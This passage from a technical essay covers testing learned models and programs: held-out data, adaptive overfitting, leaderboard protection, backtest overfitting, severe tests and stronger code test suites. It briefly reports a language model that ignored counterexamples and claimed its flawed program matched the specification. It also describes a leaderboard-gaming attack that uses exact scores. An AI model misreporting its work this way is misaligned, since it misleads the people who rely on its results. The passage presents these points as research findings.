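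Simplification scored 3.39 to 8.38 points higher than the executable variant in three settings and 2.94 points lower in the weakest one. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might harm an agent that had not yet formed a stable model. Verification scored highest in every setting, 0.62 to 8.56 points above simplification, and always cost the most. A stronger model or more effort improved every variant, often by more than the variants differed from each other.

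With GPT-5.5, having to write a program lowered the agent's score, and simplification mainly made up for that loss. The textual variant scored almost the same as the simplification variant at both effort levels, for less than half the cost.

The study's design limits what it can show about simplicity. It didn't test verification without simplification, so it doesn't show whether the replay tools depend on the simplification prompts. The verification variant's templates and fixed structure may have helped it. The prompts also gave the agent extra turns to study the game, which raised the cost to between 1.7 and 2.6 times that of the executable variant. Some of the gain may have come from this extra work rather than from simpler programs. A useful control would have given the agent the same number of prompts to review its program without mentioning simplicity.

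Each game was played once, so a single game can also shift an average by up to four points. In the weakest setting, the score on the game m0r0 fell from 94.68 without simplification to 0 with it. Excluding that game turns the average loss of 2.94 points into a gain of about 0.9. There is therefore very little evidence that simplification harms weak agents.

The study also did not test the programs on moves the agent had never made. Twin's results show that an agent can win a game with a program that mispredicts most untried moves, so a higher score does not establish that the prompts reduced memorizing.

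Rodionov later ran updated versions of the textual and verification variants with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Effort and variant | Score | Levels completed, out of 183 | Moves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high, textual | 92.34 | 178 | not reported | 32 |
| Extra high, verification | 98.97 | 183 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Maximum, textual | 95.97 | 183 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Maximum, verification | 98.77 | 183 | 7,758 | 103 |

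At maximum effort, the textual variant completed every level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline of 17,135. It had no simplification prompts, replay check or requirement to maintain a program. The variant with verification still scored higher and used fewer moves, but it cost more than three times as much. No variant in these runs used simplification alone, so the results don't show whether the prompts still helped. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

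## How much does success on held-out data prove?

Unlike a complexity penalty, a test on held-out data checks a model's predictions on cases that weren't used to build it. A lookup table usually does badly on these cases, whatever its length. Success is therefore much stronger evidence for a model than passing a consistency check against past data. But this evidence applies only to cases like the held-out ones, and it gets weaker each time the builder learns something from the test.

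### Ways to hold data back

In the simplest method, a tester holds out a random part of the records before work starts and scores the finished model on it once. This wastes data when there are few records. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) cites advice against the method for fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for an investment strategy that trades weekly.

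*Cross-validation* makes fuller use of the records. The tester divides them into k parts and builds the model k times, leaving out a different part each time and testing on it. With the doubling machine's three records and k = 3, a lookup table never has an answer for the missing record. In the round without 5, the patched program adds one and returns 6 instead of 10. "Multiply by a fixed number" is right in every round. The scores describe a way of building models rather than one finished model, so each round has to start from nothing, which a computer can do but a person who has seen all three records can't.

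Holding out random records is a poor test when neighbouring records resemble each other. A table that copies the nearest recorded day will predict Tuesday's temperature quite well if it contains Monday's and Wednesday's. Testers can avoid this by building the model on earlier records and testing it on later ones. Bailey and colleagues point out that the builder then can't use the most recent observations, which are often the best guide to what comes next.

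A tester can also wait for data that do not exist yet. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) praises Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Nobody can fit a model to future data, so registering predictions in advance is the safest of these methods. It is also the slowest, except in games, where Twin can register a prediction before every move.

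### How many cases are enough

Suppose somebody fixes a model and then tests it on n independent random cases from some source. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

probability of a larger difference ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

To make this probability at most δ, we need 2e^(−2ε²n) ≤ δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 2ε²n ≥ ln(2/δ), so it is enough to have

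n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error rate within 0.05 at 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The formula gives 3.69/0.005, or 738 cases.

If a tester scores k models on the same cases, any of the k results could be misleading. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that adding up each result's probability of being misleading changes the 2 in the formula to 2k.

| Models chosen beforehand | Held-out cases needed |
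|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |

Estimating error rates more precisely requires many more extra cases than testing additional models does. Estimating one model's error rate to within 0.01 takes 18,445 cases. If the model makes no mistakes, far fewer cases are enough to bound its error rate. A model with a true error rate above 5% would get 59 random cases in a row right less than 5% of the time.

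Unlike the Occam bound, this formula does not depend on how complicated the model is or how many other models its builder could have chosen. The Occam bound required about 730 million pictures for a network trained on CIFAR10. The dataset's 10,000 test pictures are enough to estimate the same network's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, if nobody used them to build or choose the network.

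### What feedback does to the guarantee

That condition fails as soon as the builder uses a test result to change the model. Suppose the tester reports only "pass" or "fail", and the builder submits ten models in turn. There are two possible second models, depending on the first answer, then four possible third models, and so on up to 512 possible tenth models. The guarantee has to cover all 1,023 models the builder could submit, which takes 2,124 cases, compared with 1,199 for ten models chosen beforehand. Each further round adds about 139 cases. An exact score reveals more than a pass or fail, so it requires even more cases.

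Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits exact scores. In a competition with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, a competitor could submit 1,000 random lists of answers, keep those that score above half, and take a majority vote of them for each label. Each kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote should score about 61% on those labels but only 50% on new ones. If the competitor had chosen all the lists before seeing any scores, every score would have been within about 3.6 points of the list's true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

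An honest analyst can overfit to held-out data by reusing it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random and unrelated, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets of records, then combined the 500 that looked strongest in training. The combined model scored over 63% on the held-out records. Checking each attribute on those records was a sensible precaution, but afterwards the records could no longer provide a fair test of the final model. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the result.

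Hidden tests for coding agents lose their value in the same way if developers keep choosing agents by their hidden scores.

### A reusable held-out set

Dwork and colleagues designed a method, *Thresholdout*, that lets an analyst consult held-out data many times. The analyst never sees the data and can only ask for the average of some quantity, such as how often a model is right. For each question, the method works as follows:

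1. It calculates the average on the training records and on the held-out records.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, after adding some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with a little noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget has run out, it answers no more questions.

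Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 70% in training and 69% on held-out data, the method reports 70%, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the held-out score is 58% instead, the method reports that score with random noise added, which hides the effect of any single record. The method relies on *differential privacy*, a property of procedures whose output hardly changes when one record changes. Because the analyst can learn almost nothing about particular records, they can't fit a model to them.

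The number of questions tested on n held-out records can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that can test a wider range of hypotheses and recommends using it to confirm results before publication.

The proven guarantee requires too much data for most uses. For 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 6.9 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. In their simulation, they used less noise and only 10,000 held-out records, and the method still prevented the false 63%. When they made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good model. These results are encouraging, but the simulation tested only one kind of analyst, and the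 theorem does not cover the settings it used.

### Leaderboards

Competitions need less than this, because a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Blum and Hardt's method, the *Ladder*, publishes a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best error rate of 20%, a submission with an error rate of 19.6% still gets 20%, while one with 18.7% gets 19%, because published scores are rounded to the nearest point.

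The random lists in the attack now reveal very little, since hardly any beat the best score by the required margin. With k submissions and n cases, the Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, while an attack can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow with the square root of k/n. Going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the Ladder's limit by about 1.4 and the ordinary leaderboard's error under attack by 10. A competitor with many accounts can partly get around this protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder then needs a number of cases proportional to the number of accounts.

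Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents cheating.

The Ladder's rule may also explain why heavily used test sets often hold up. If researchers only look for a clear improvement on the previous best, they are in effect already following that rule.

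### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same test pictures from CIFAR10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures, 2,000 for CIFAR10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested dozens of existing models on these pictures.

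| Dataset and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

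"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing image classifiers on new test sets, collected by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' rankings barely changed. Chance can't explain drops this large, since a test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point.

Overfitting to the old test pictures is also an unlikely explanation. Later models tended to lose the least accuracy, though overfitting should have made them lose the most, since they had gone through more tuning on those pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the old pictures might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which their experiment could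 not detect.

The researchers think the new pictures were slightly harder. Paid workers had looked at candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given object. On a test set built from the pictures that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On a set with a selection rate close to that of the original pictures, it was 11.8 points lower. The pictures in both new sets were correctly labeled and came from the same website.

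The old test sets therefore ranked models reliably, but their scores were a poor guide to how often a model would be right about new pictures. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to new cases drawn from the same source as the test cases, and even a careful attempt to recreate that source changed the measured accuracy by more than ten points.

Recent work on world models partly addresses this problem by using more than one test. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that simulate Atari games, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out recordings. They then tested the chosen program on a separate session of random play. This second test matters because the chosen program's score on the first is likely to be too high. They also used held-out accuracy to choose how far ahead to predict, but with only four options this probably made little difference.

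### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors routinely use past data to select trading strategies. A *backtest* calculates how a strategy would have performed on historical prices. The usual score is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. Many investors would be pleased with a yearly ratio of 1.

A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but over one year of data its measured ratio varies roughly like a standard normal variable. Anyone who tries several strategies and keeps the best will usually keep a lucky one. A formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* gives the expected ratio of the winner:

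| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio on one year of data | Best ratio on five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

On new data, the winner's expected ratio is still zero. The figures assume that the strategies are independent. Variations on one idea aren't independent of each other, so a researcher has to try more of them to get the same effect.

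Bailey and colleagues also describe a fraud that uses genuine predictions. An adviser e-mails 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month, the adviser repeats the split among only those who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct predictions in a row, all made in advance. Registering predictions therefore protects against this fraud only if the forecaster has to register every one.

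Bailey and colleagues criticize held-out tests because the tests don't account for how many strategies a researcher tried. The formula with 2k can correct for that number if it is known, so the main problem is that researchers rarely report it.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Their remedy uses the results of every strategy tried. The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) is the probability that the strategy with the best past results will do worse than the median strategy on other data. They estimate it like this:

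1. Make a table of profits and losses, with a row for each day and a column for each strategy.
2. Cut the rows into 16 equal blocks, keeping the days in order within each block.
3. Choose eight blocks for selection and use the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each way, find the best strategy on the selection blocks and its rank on the test blocks.
5. Count how often that strategy falls in the bottom half.

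The researchers generated about four years of random prices and searched 8,800 rules for trading on certain days of the month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at under 1%. That test didn't account for the other rules they had tried. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55%, so choosing the best rule was no better than picking one at random. They then added a real monthly pattern to another random series. The best rule's ratio was 1.54, not much higher, but the PBO fell to 13%.

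Bailey and colleagues suggest 5% as a customary limit for the PBO, and by that standard an investor would have rejected the rule that exploited the real pattern. A high PBO can also arise when all the strategies work about equally well, since the winner's rank is then mostly luck. The estimate is too low if the researcher leaves out failed attempts, and it doesn't account for market changes that are absent from the data. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing strategies by their PBO, because that would turn it into another score to overfit.

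### When the memorizer passes

So far, testing on new data has exposed the models that had memorized the old data. The test doesn't work if the new cases are nearly the same as the old ones. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) built a small simulation of a software project, with a backlog of work, a level of technical debt and a number of bugs. One rule increases the number of bugs by a quarter of the debt, rounded down.

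They built a nearest-neighbour table from 10,000 transitions produced by random actions. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and returns what happened there. They compared the table with a small neural network trained on the same transitions and with a program that a language model had written from the rules.

The table completed all eight test runs without an error. But those runs mostly covered ordinary situations, which random actions had already produced many times. The researchers also wrote probes to test every branch of the rules, including unusual cases such as empty queues. The table scored 30% on these probes, the neural network 50% and the program 100%.

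Both of the table's scores are correct, but they measure its accuracy on cases from different sources. If future situations resemble the test runs, the table will predict them as well as the true rules would. However, a planner searches for unusual sequences of actions that lead somewhere useful, so it is likely to reach situations the table doesn't cover. Twin's programs were likewise less accurate on untried actions than on the moves Twin chose.

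The comparison that gave the program a perfect score was unfair, because the language model had the written rules. Schwoebel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 1,000 transitions and no written rules. The language model's programs averaged 43% on the probes, the network 40%, and the table 17%. When the researchers multiplied the quantities by ten, the programs still scored 43%, while the network and table scored zero.

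A larger language model reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but did no better on the probes. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which random actions rarely built up enough debt to show how debt affects bugs. More held-out runs of the same kind could not have revealed the error.

### Testing forecasts on events that have already happened

A model's builder may be familiar with a held-out period even if it was never in their dataset. Bailey and colleagues note that an experienced financial researcher knows roughly how markets moved in that period and may use this knowledge without meaning to.

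The problem is much worse when the forecaster is a language model, because its training text may include reports of the events it is supposed to predict, which testers call *leakage*. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability but has memorized the outcomes of 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions. It gets those right and guesses half of the rest correctly, so it scores 80%. A model that has memorized nothing but forecasts with 80% accuracy gets the same score. Asking more questions about the same period measures the score more precisely but doesn't help distinguish the two models.

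Telling the model to ignore what it knows is unreliable, because neither the model nor the tester can easily tell a memory from a good inference. Removing names and dates makes recall harder, but it also removes information the model would need to make a forecast without relying on memory of the outcome.

Testing only on events from after the model's training data end is safer. The tester can also compare accuracy on events before and after that date. A sharp drop suggests that memorization helped with the earlier events, although the later questions might be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures apparently were.

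Leakage can also come from outside the model. A model that searches the web may find an article written after the event, or an older page that somebody has since updated. The choice of question can also reveal the answer, because few people would ask whether a particular medium-sized bank will fail next March unless they already knew that it did.

Registering forecasts before the events happen avoids all of these leaks, but collecting enough results takes a long time. A team that gets ten answers a week would need 74 weeks to collect 738, and longer if many questions depend on the same election or war, because those answers are not independent. By then the model's developers would probably have replaced it.

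## How can a verifier search for the cases a model gets wrong?

In a *falsification-seeking test*, the tester asks how the model might be wrong, then chooses a case on which a wrong model would probably fail. Held-out games chosen at random will usually miss errors in situations that random play rarely reaches, even if the builder never sees those games.

### How random games miss a rule

Suppose a rule affects a fraction r of random games. Each game misses it with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all miss it with probability

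(1 − r)^N.

Aguilar Martín applies this formula to the board game with the extra tiebreak. If both players' generals survive for 100 moves, the tiebreak gives the win to the player with more pieces. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, so r is 0.0253. A check on 40 random games misses the tiebreak with probability 0.36, and it takes 117 games to bring that probability below 0.05.

| Rule | Random games it decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Games needed for a chance below 5% |
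|---|---|---|---|
| A Connect Four variant: filling the top of the centre column wins | 12% | 0.6% | 24 |
| Tiebreak after 100 moves | 2.5% | 36% | 117 |
| Tiebreak after 140 moves | 0.67% | 77% | about 450 |

To measure how much the missing tiebreak hurts play, Aguilar Martín wrote a model without it and gave the model to a planner, which played 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner without the tiebreak scored 0.404. A planner with the true rules scored 0.495 against a copy of itself, so the missing rule lowered the score by 0.091 per game. Multiplying this by the chance that the check misses the error gives the expected loss from relying on the check, which is about 0.033 per game with 40 random games and less than 0.005 with 117.

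The same thing happened when a language model wrote the programs. In each of 20 attempts, it received the rules without the tiebreak and a sample of 40 random games. Nine of its programs passed by reproducing every recorded move, and none of their samples contained a game decided by the tiebreak. These nine programs scored 0.345, compared with 0.499 for the true rules. Ten other samples did contain such a game, and none of the programs written from them passed. When the language model received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed, and they scored 0.471.

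In the smaller games that Aguilar Martín tried, no program that passed the random check went wrong on positions the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, an exhaustive check of all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 possible moves found no relevant errors. In Connect Four, every added rule that mattered much to a planner also came up often in random play. The tiebreak is different because skilled players tend to keep their generals alive until the move limit, while random players blunder long before it.

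The language models did not fix the error once it was found, however. In 12 more attempts, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's own, but no model added the tiebreak. Nine of the final programs got about 99.9% of the recorded moves right, with only the tiebreak wrong. The models probably trusted the written rules, which left the tiebreak out. One version of Claude Sonnet considered the mismatches and concluded that its program "already matched the specification". Agents in ARC-AGI-3 have no written rules, and some find the right rule after a counterexample.

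### A model that passes 8,156 checks and loses every game

Aguilar Martín also invented a game, Beacon, to show how badly a random check can fail. Each player secretly receives a type, 0 or 1. For eight turns, each player chooses between two moves, one safe and one that loses at once. Which move is safe depends on the turn and the player's own type, so players who know their type always survive. Anyone who watches a safe move can also work out the type of the player who made it. In the last round, each player guesses the other's type. If only one is right, that player wins, and otherwise the game is a draw.

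The model for this game includes a function that infers the opponent's type from the moves so far. Aguilar Martín wrote a version by hand that is correct until the last round and then returns the opposite type. Two random players both survive to the last round with probability (1/2)^16, or 1 in 65,536, so 2,000 random games miss the error with probability 0.97. The function made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games. A planner that used it lost all 1,200 of its games, while planners with the correct function always draw.

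Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between skilled players exposed the error, producing four mismatches in 8,190 checks. A search that explored the deepest positions first also found it, after 17 positions. Beacon is unusually easy to search because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one line to follow. In most games the number of lines grows exponentially with depth, and a search that stops early without finding an error does not rule out errors in the positions it never reached.

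The success of a single skilled game also shows that the usual guarantee covers only the kind of play tested. If someone fixes a model in advance and it passes N independent games, then with 95% confidence the same kind of play would reach an error in at most about 3/N of games. For 2,000 random games, that limit is 0.15%. The limit holds for the Beacon model but doesn't help its user, since skilled players reach the error every time. If half of the 2,000 games came from skilled players, the guarantee would also cover skilled play, with a limit of 0.3%. But that test requires a skilled player and access to the true rules, and someone exploring an unfamiliar game has neither.

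### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo turned this idea into a general requirement. On her account, passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. She calls such a test *severe*. Popper similarly demanded risky predictions, but Mayo's requirement concerns how often the testing procedure would catch an error, which a tester can sometimes calculate.

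| Check | Error | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the records that filled a lookup table | The table has no rule for new cases | 0% |
| 40 random games | The tiebreak is missing | 64% |
| 117 random games | The tiebreak is missing | 95% |
| 2,000 random games of Beacon | The final guess is reversed | 3% |
| 1,999 random games and one skilled game of Beacon | The final guess is reversed | 100% |

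As the table shows, the number of cases is a poor measure of a test's severity. Severity also depends on the error. The 2,000 random games would be a severe test for a mistake in Beacon's opening moves, because every game includes them. But a tester can calculate the chance of catching an error only if they have thought of that error, and nobody may have thought of the missing rule.

### The 2-4-6 task

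People often choose tests that their own guess would pass. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

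Only six students got it right on their first announcement. Most of the others named something narrower, such as "numbers increasing in steps of two". With that guess in mind, only one kind of test helps:

| Numbers tested | Fits "steps of two" | Fits the true rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | The guess survives |
| 6, 4, 2 | No | No | The guess survives |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |

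A student can keep writing sets like the first one forever, and they will all fit. Wason calculated the ratio of sets that contradicted the students' stated reasons to sets that agreed with them. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Of those 22, 15 had tried no sets that contradicted their reasons. The 22 also tested fewer sets before announcing a rule, an average of 3.7 compared with 8.0 for the six. After students learned that a rule was wrong, the next set they chose still fitted it in more than half of cases. Three students announced the same wrong rule again in different words.

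Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better described as a *positive test strategy*, testing cases that one expects to fit. This differs from avoiding refutation, because a positive test can fail. If the guess had been "increasing numbers" and the true rule "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 would have been a positive test and would have refuted the guess. Positive tests can expose a guess that is too broad but not one that is too narrow, and Wason's first example led students towards narrow guesses.

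A tester usually doesn't know which mistake the model contains, so it makes sense to test both the cases the model accepts and the cases it rejects. A planner that tries only the moves its model recommends tests only the cases the model accepts. If a wall is missing from the model, the planner will discover it by walking into it. But if the model has a wall where the real game has a door, the planner may never try to go through.

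Having someone else do the testing may also help. In the experiments reported in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently looked for disconfirming cases when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Wason's task to 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with up to 45 guesses each. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and combinations that tried more contradicting cases tended to find the rule more often. The researchers then prompted the models either to reverse some property of their last test or to find two rules, the hidden one and its opposite. Psychologists had developed both kinds of prompt for people. For models that reason at length before answering, these prompts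 raised average success from 42% to 56%.

However, the second prompt worsened the results of most models without such reasoning. Success also does not depend only on looking for contradictions. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though it then tried proportionally fewer contradicting cases. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found that a high share of positive tests strongly predicted failure in rule-discovery games. As in Wason's task, its designers expected positive tests to be largely useless, so neither result shows that models should avoid positive tests in general.

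### Learning by asking questions

Lehmann and colleagues trace the idea of identifying a machine by experiment to Edward Moore in 1956 and mention Dana Angluin's 1987 work on learning from queries and counterexamples. Angluin's learner can make two kinds of query. A *membership query* requests the real system's response to one input. An *equivalence query* submits a complete model, and the reply is either confirmation that the model is right or a counterexample.

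Suppose a box has a button and a lamp. The lamp is on whenever the number of presses so far is a multiple of three, including zero.

1. The learner uses membership queries to find that the lamp is on after no presses and off after one or two.
2. It proposes that the lamp goes off at the first press and stays off. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, since the lamp is on after three presses.
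3. The learner now compares the box after one press with the box after two. The lamp is off both times, but one more press leaves it off in the first case and turns it on in the second. The box must therefore be in two different hidden states.
4. The learner proposes a model with three states, and the equivalence query finds no counterexample.

Past data could have misled the learner here until someone pressed the button three times. Angluin proved that a learner with both kinds of query can identify any finite-state machine exactly. The number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

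Membership queries alone can have little chance of finding a model's error. A lock with a four-digit code rejects 9,999 of the 10,000 possible inputs, so the model "always reject" passes almost every test. An equivalence query would return the code immediately, but it requires someone or something that can answer it, such as the verifier with a full specification in CEGIS. For an unfamiliar system, the usual substitute is to compare the model with the system on random inputs, which again leaves a (1 − r)^N chance of missing an error.

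Even membership queries are difficult in ARC-AGI-3, because an agent can't put the game into any position it likes and every experiment counts as a move. Lehmann and colleagues also cite work in which leading AI agents became unreliable at planning queries and combining the evidence as the machines they studied got larger.

### Choosing a test that rival models disagree about

An agent that can run only a few experiments should choose ones for which its candidate models predict different results. For the doubling machine, the input 7 distinguishes "double the input" from "add one" because the first returns 14 and the second returns 8, whereas both return 2 for the input 1.

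With many candidates, the best test splits them nearly in half. In the word-splitting task, SynGuar had up to 18 programs left after twelve examples and required 137 more random examples. If one of the 18 was right and every new test ruled out half of those remaining, five tests would be enough. Real tests rarely split the candidates so evenly, and some programs may behave identically on every input, but well-chosen tests can still greatly reduce the number needed.

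The same method could find the tiebreak in Aguilar Martín's game. Given one model with the tiebreak and one without, a search for positions where they disagree would find those at the 100-move limit with unequal pieces. Random games might be needed to come up with the second model, but not for the search itself. If every candidate model lacks the tiebreak, the search will miss these positions because the models all give the same wrong result there.

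Lehmann and colleagues report that some ARC-AGI-3 systems choose moves this way. Their own system, Tycho, keeps only some of the programs that fit the record and doesn't assign them probabilities. It therefore can't calculate which move would be most informative, so its agents have to judge this themselves.

### Tests without a known answer

All of these methods need the correct answer for each test case, but two others don't. In *property-based testing*, a programmer states a property that every output should have, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. A sorting program's output, for example, should be in order and contain the same items as the input. A tester can check this for any list without knowing the sorted version in advance.

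*Metamorphic testing* checks how the output changes when the input changes. If the roads between two towns run both ways, the shortest route should be equally long in either direction, whatever the length is. The renaming test for the train puzzles works the same way, because new names should not change which trains a rule sends east.

Here is one test of each kind for programs that might describe the doubling machine:

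| Program | The output for a whole number is even | Doubling the input doubles the output |
|---|---|---|
| Double the input | Pass | Pass |
| Add one, except that 3 gives 6 and 5 gives 10 | Fail: 4 gives 5 | Fail: 3 gives 6, but 6 gives 7 |
| Triple the input | Fail: 1 gives 3 | Pass |
| Multiply the input by four | Pass | Pass |

Together, the tests reject the patched program and "triple the input" without using any recorded answers. However, they accept "multiply the input by four", even though the single record "1 gives 2" would rule it out. Such tests are therefore best used alongside a consistency check.

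Aguilar Martín compares the random check on world models to property-based testing with QuickCheck, a tool from 2000, and notes that in both, random inputs rarely reach unusual cases unless the tester steers the generator towards them.

### Testing the tests

Passing a test suite means little if a faulty program would also have passed. *Mutation testing* measures how well a suite detects faults. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, puts one small fault in each, and counts how many of these *mutants* fail at least one test.

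Suppose a program admits anyone aged 18 or over, and the tests use the ages 10 and 30. A mutant that admits only people aged 19 or over passes both tests, so the tester knows to add the age 18. Some mutants can't fail any test because the change doesn't affect the program's output. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers can return either one when they are equal.

The method needs a correct program to start from, which an agent in an unfamiliar game lacks. The agent could still apply the idea to its own model by removing one rule at a time and replaying the record. If the model still passes without a rule, the record contains no evidence for that rule. This won't reveal rules that the model never had.

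Researchers also use mutation to check verifiers themselves. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one check at a time in the verifiers of existing benchmarks and required each change to alter the verdict on at least one of their test cases. This and other audits helped them exclude faulty tasks. They discarded all 37 tasks from one benchmark, 35 of them because its software counted skipped tests as passes.

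### What larger test suites found

Programmers had long used automatically generated tests to find bugs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, applied them to HumanEval, the standard set of 164 programming exercises, and increased the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764.1. For each exercise, they showed ChatGPT a correct solution and asked it for about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The correct solution supplied the expected output for each new input.

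| Model | Exercises solved, original tests | Exercises solved, larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |

The larger test suite changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, moving Phind-CodeLlama ahead of ChatGPT. In one exercise, a program had to return the items that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the items and then removed repeats in a way that can lose the order. The original tests did not expose this error, but a test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1 did.

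The larger suite also helped find the errors in HumanEval's own solutions. One solution, a function for checking dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per exercise, choosing those that ran different parts of the program, detected mutants or detected wrong programs written by other language models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this small suite, close to its 76.2% on the full one. The tests that had detected other models' mistakes were the most useful, which suggests that past errors are a good predictor of where a new model will fail.

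The original tests are still too weak, and *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) replaced them with the larger suites for both HumanEval and another standard benchmark. For the second benchmark, this raised the average from 3 tests per task to 105.

### Tests written by language models

Liu and colleagues had correct solutions to compare with. Without them, a language model has to work out both the test input and the right answer, and it often gets the answer wrong. According to *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), earlier work often found that 34% to 62% of the unit tests written by language models were invalid. Taking the answers from the program under test doesn't help, because the program's mistakes then count as correct. The paper's method uses a language model to generate several versions of both the tests and the program, and keeps the tests on which they agree. This improves validity, but versions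 from the same model can share the same mistake.

Another approach is to train a model to find errors. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which one model both solves problems and tries to break solutions. A useful test is one that the correct solution passes and the wrong candidate fails. Requiring the correct solution to pass prevents the model from succeeding with impossible tests like those in *ImpossibleBench*. Training requires a correct solution for every problem, but the trained model can write tests without one.

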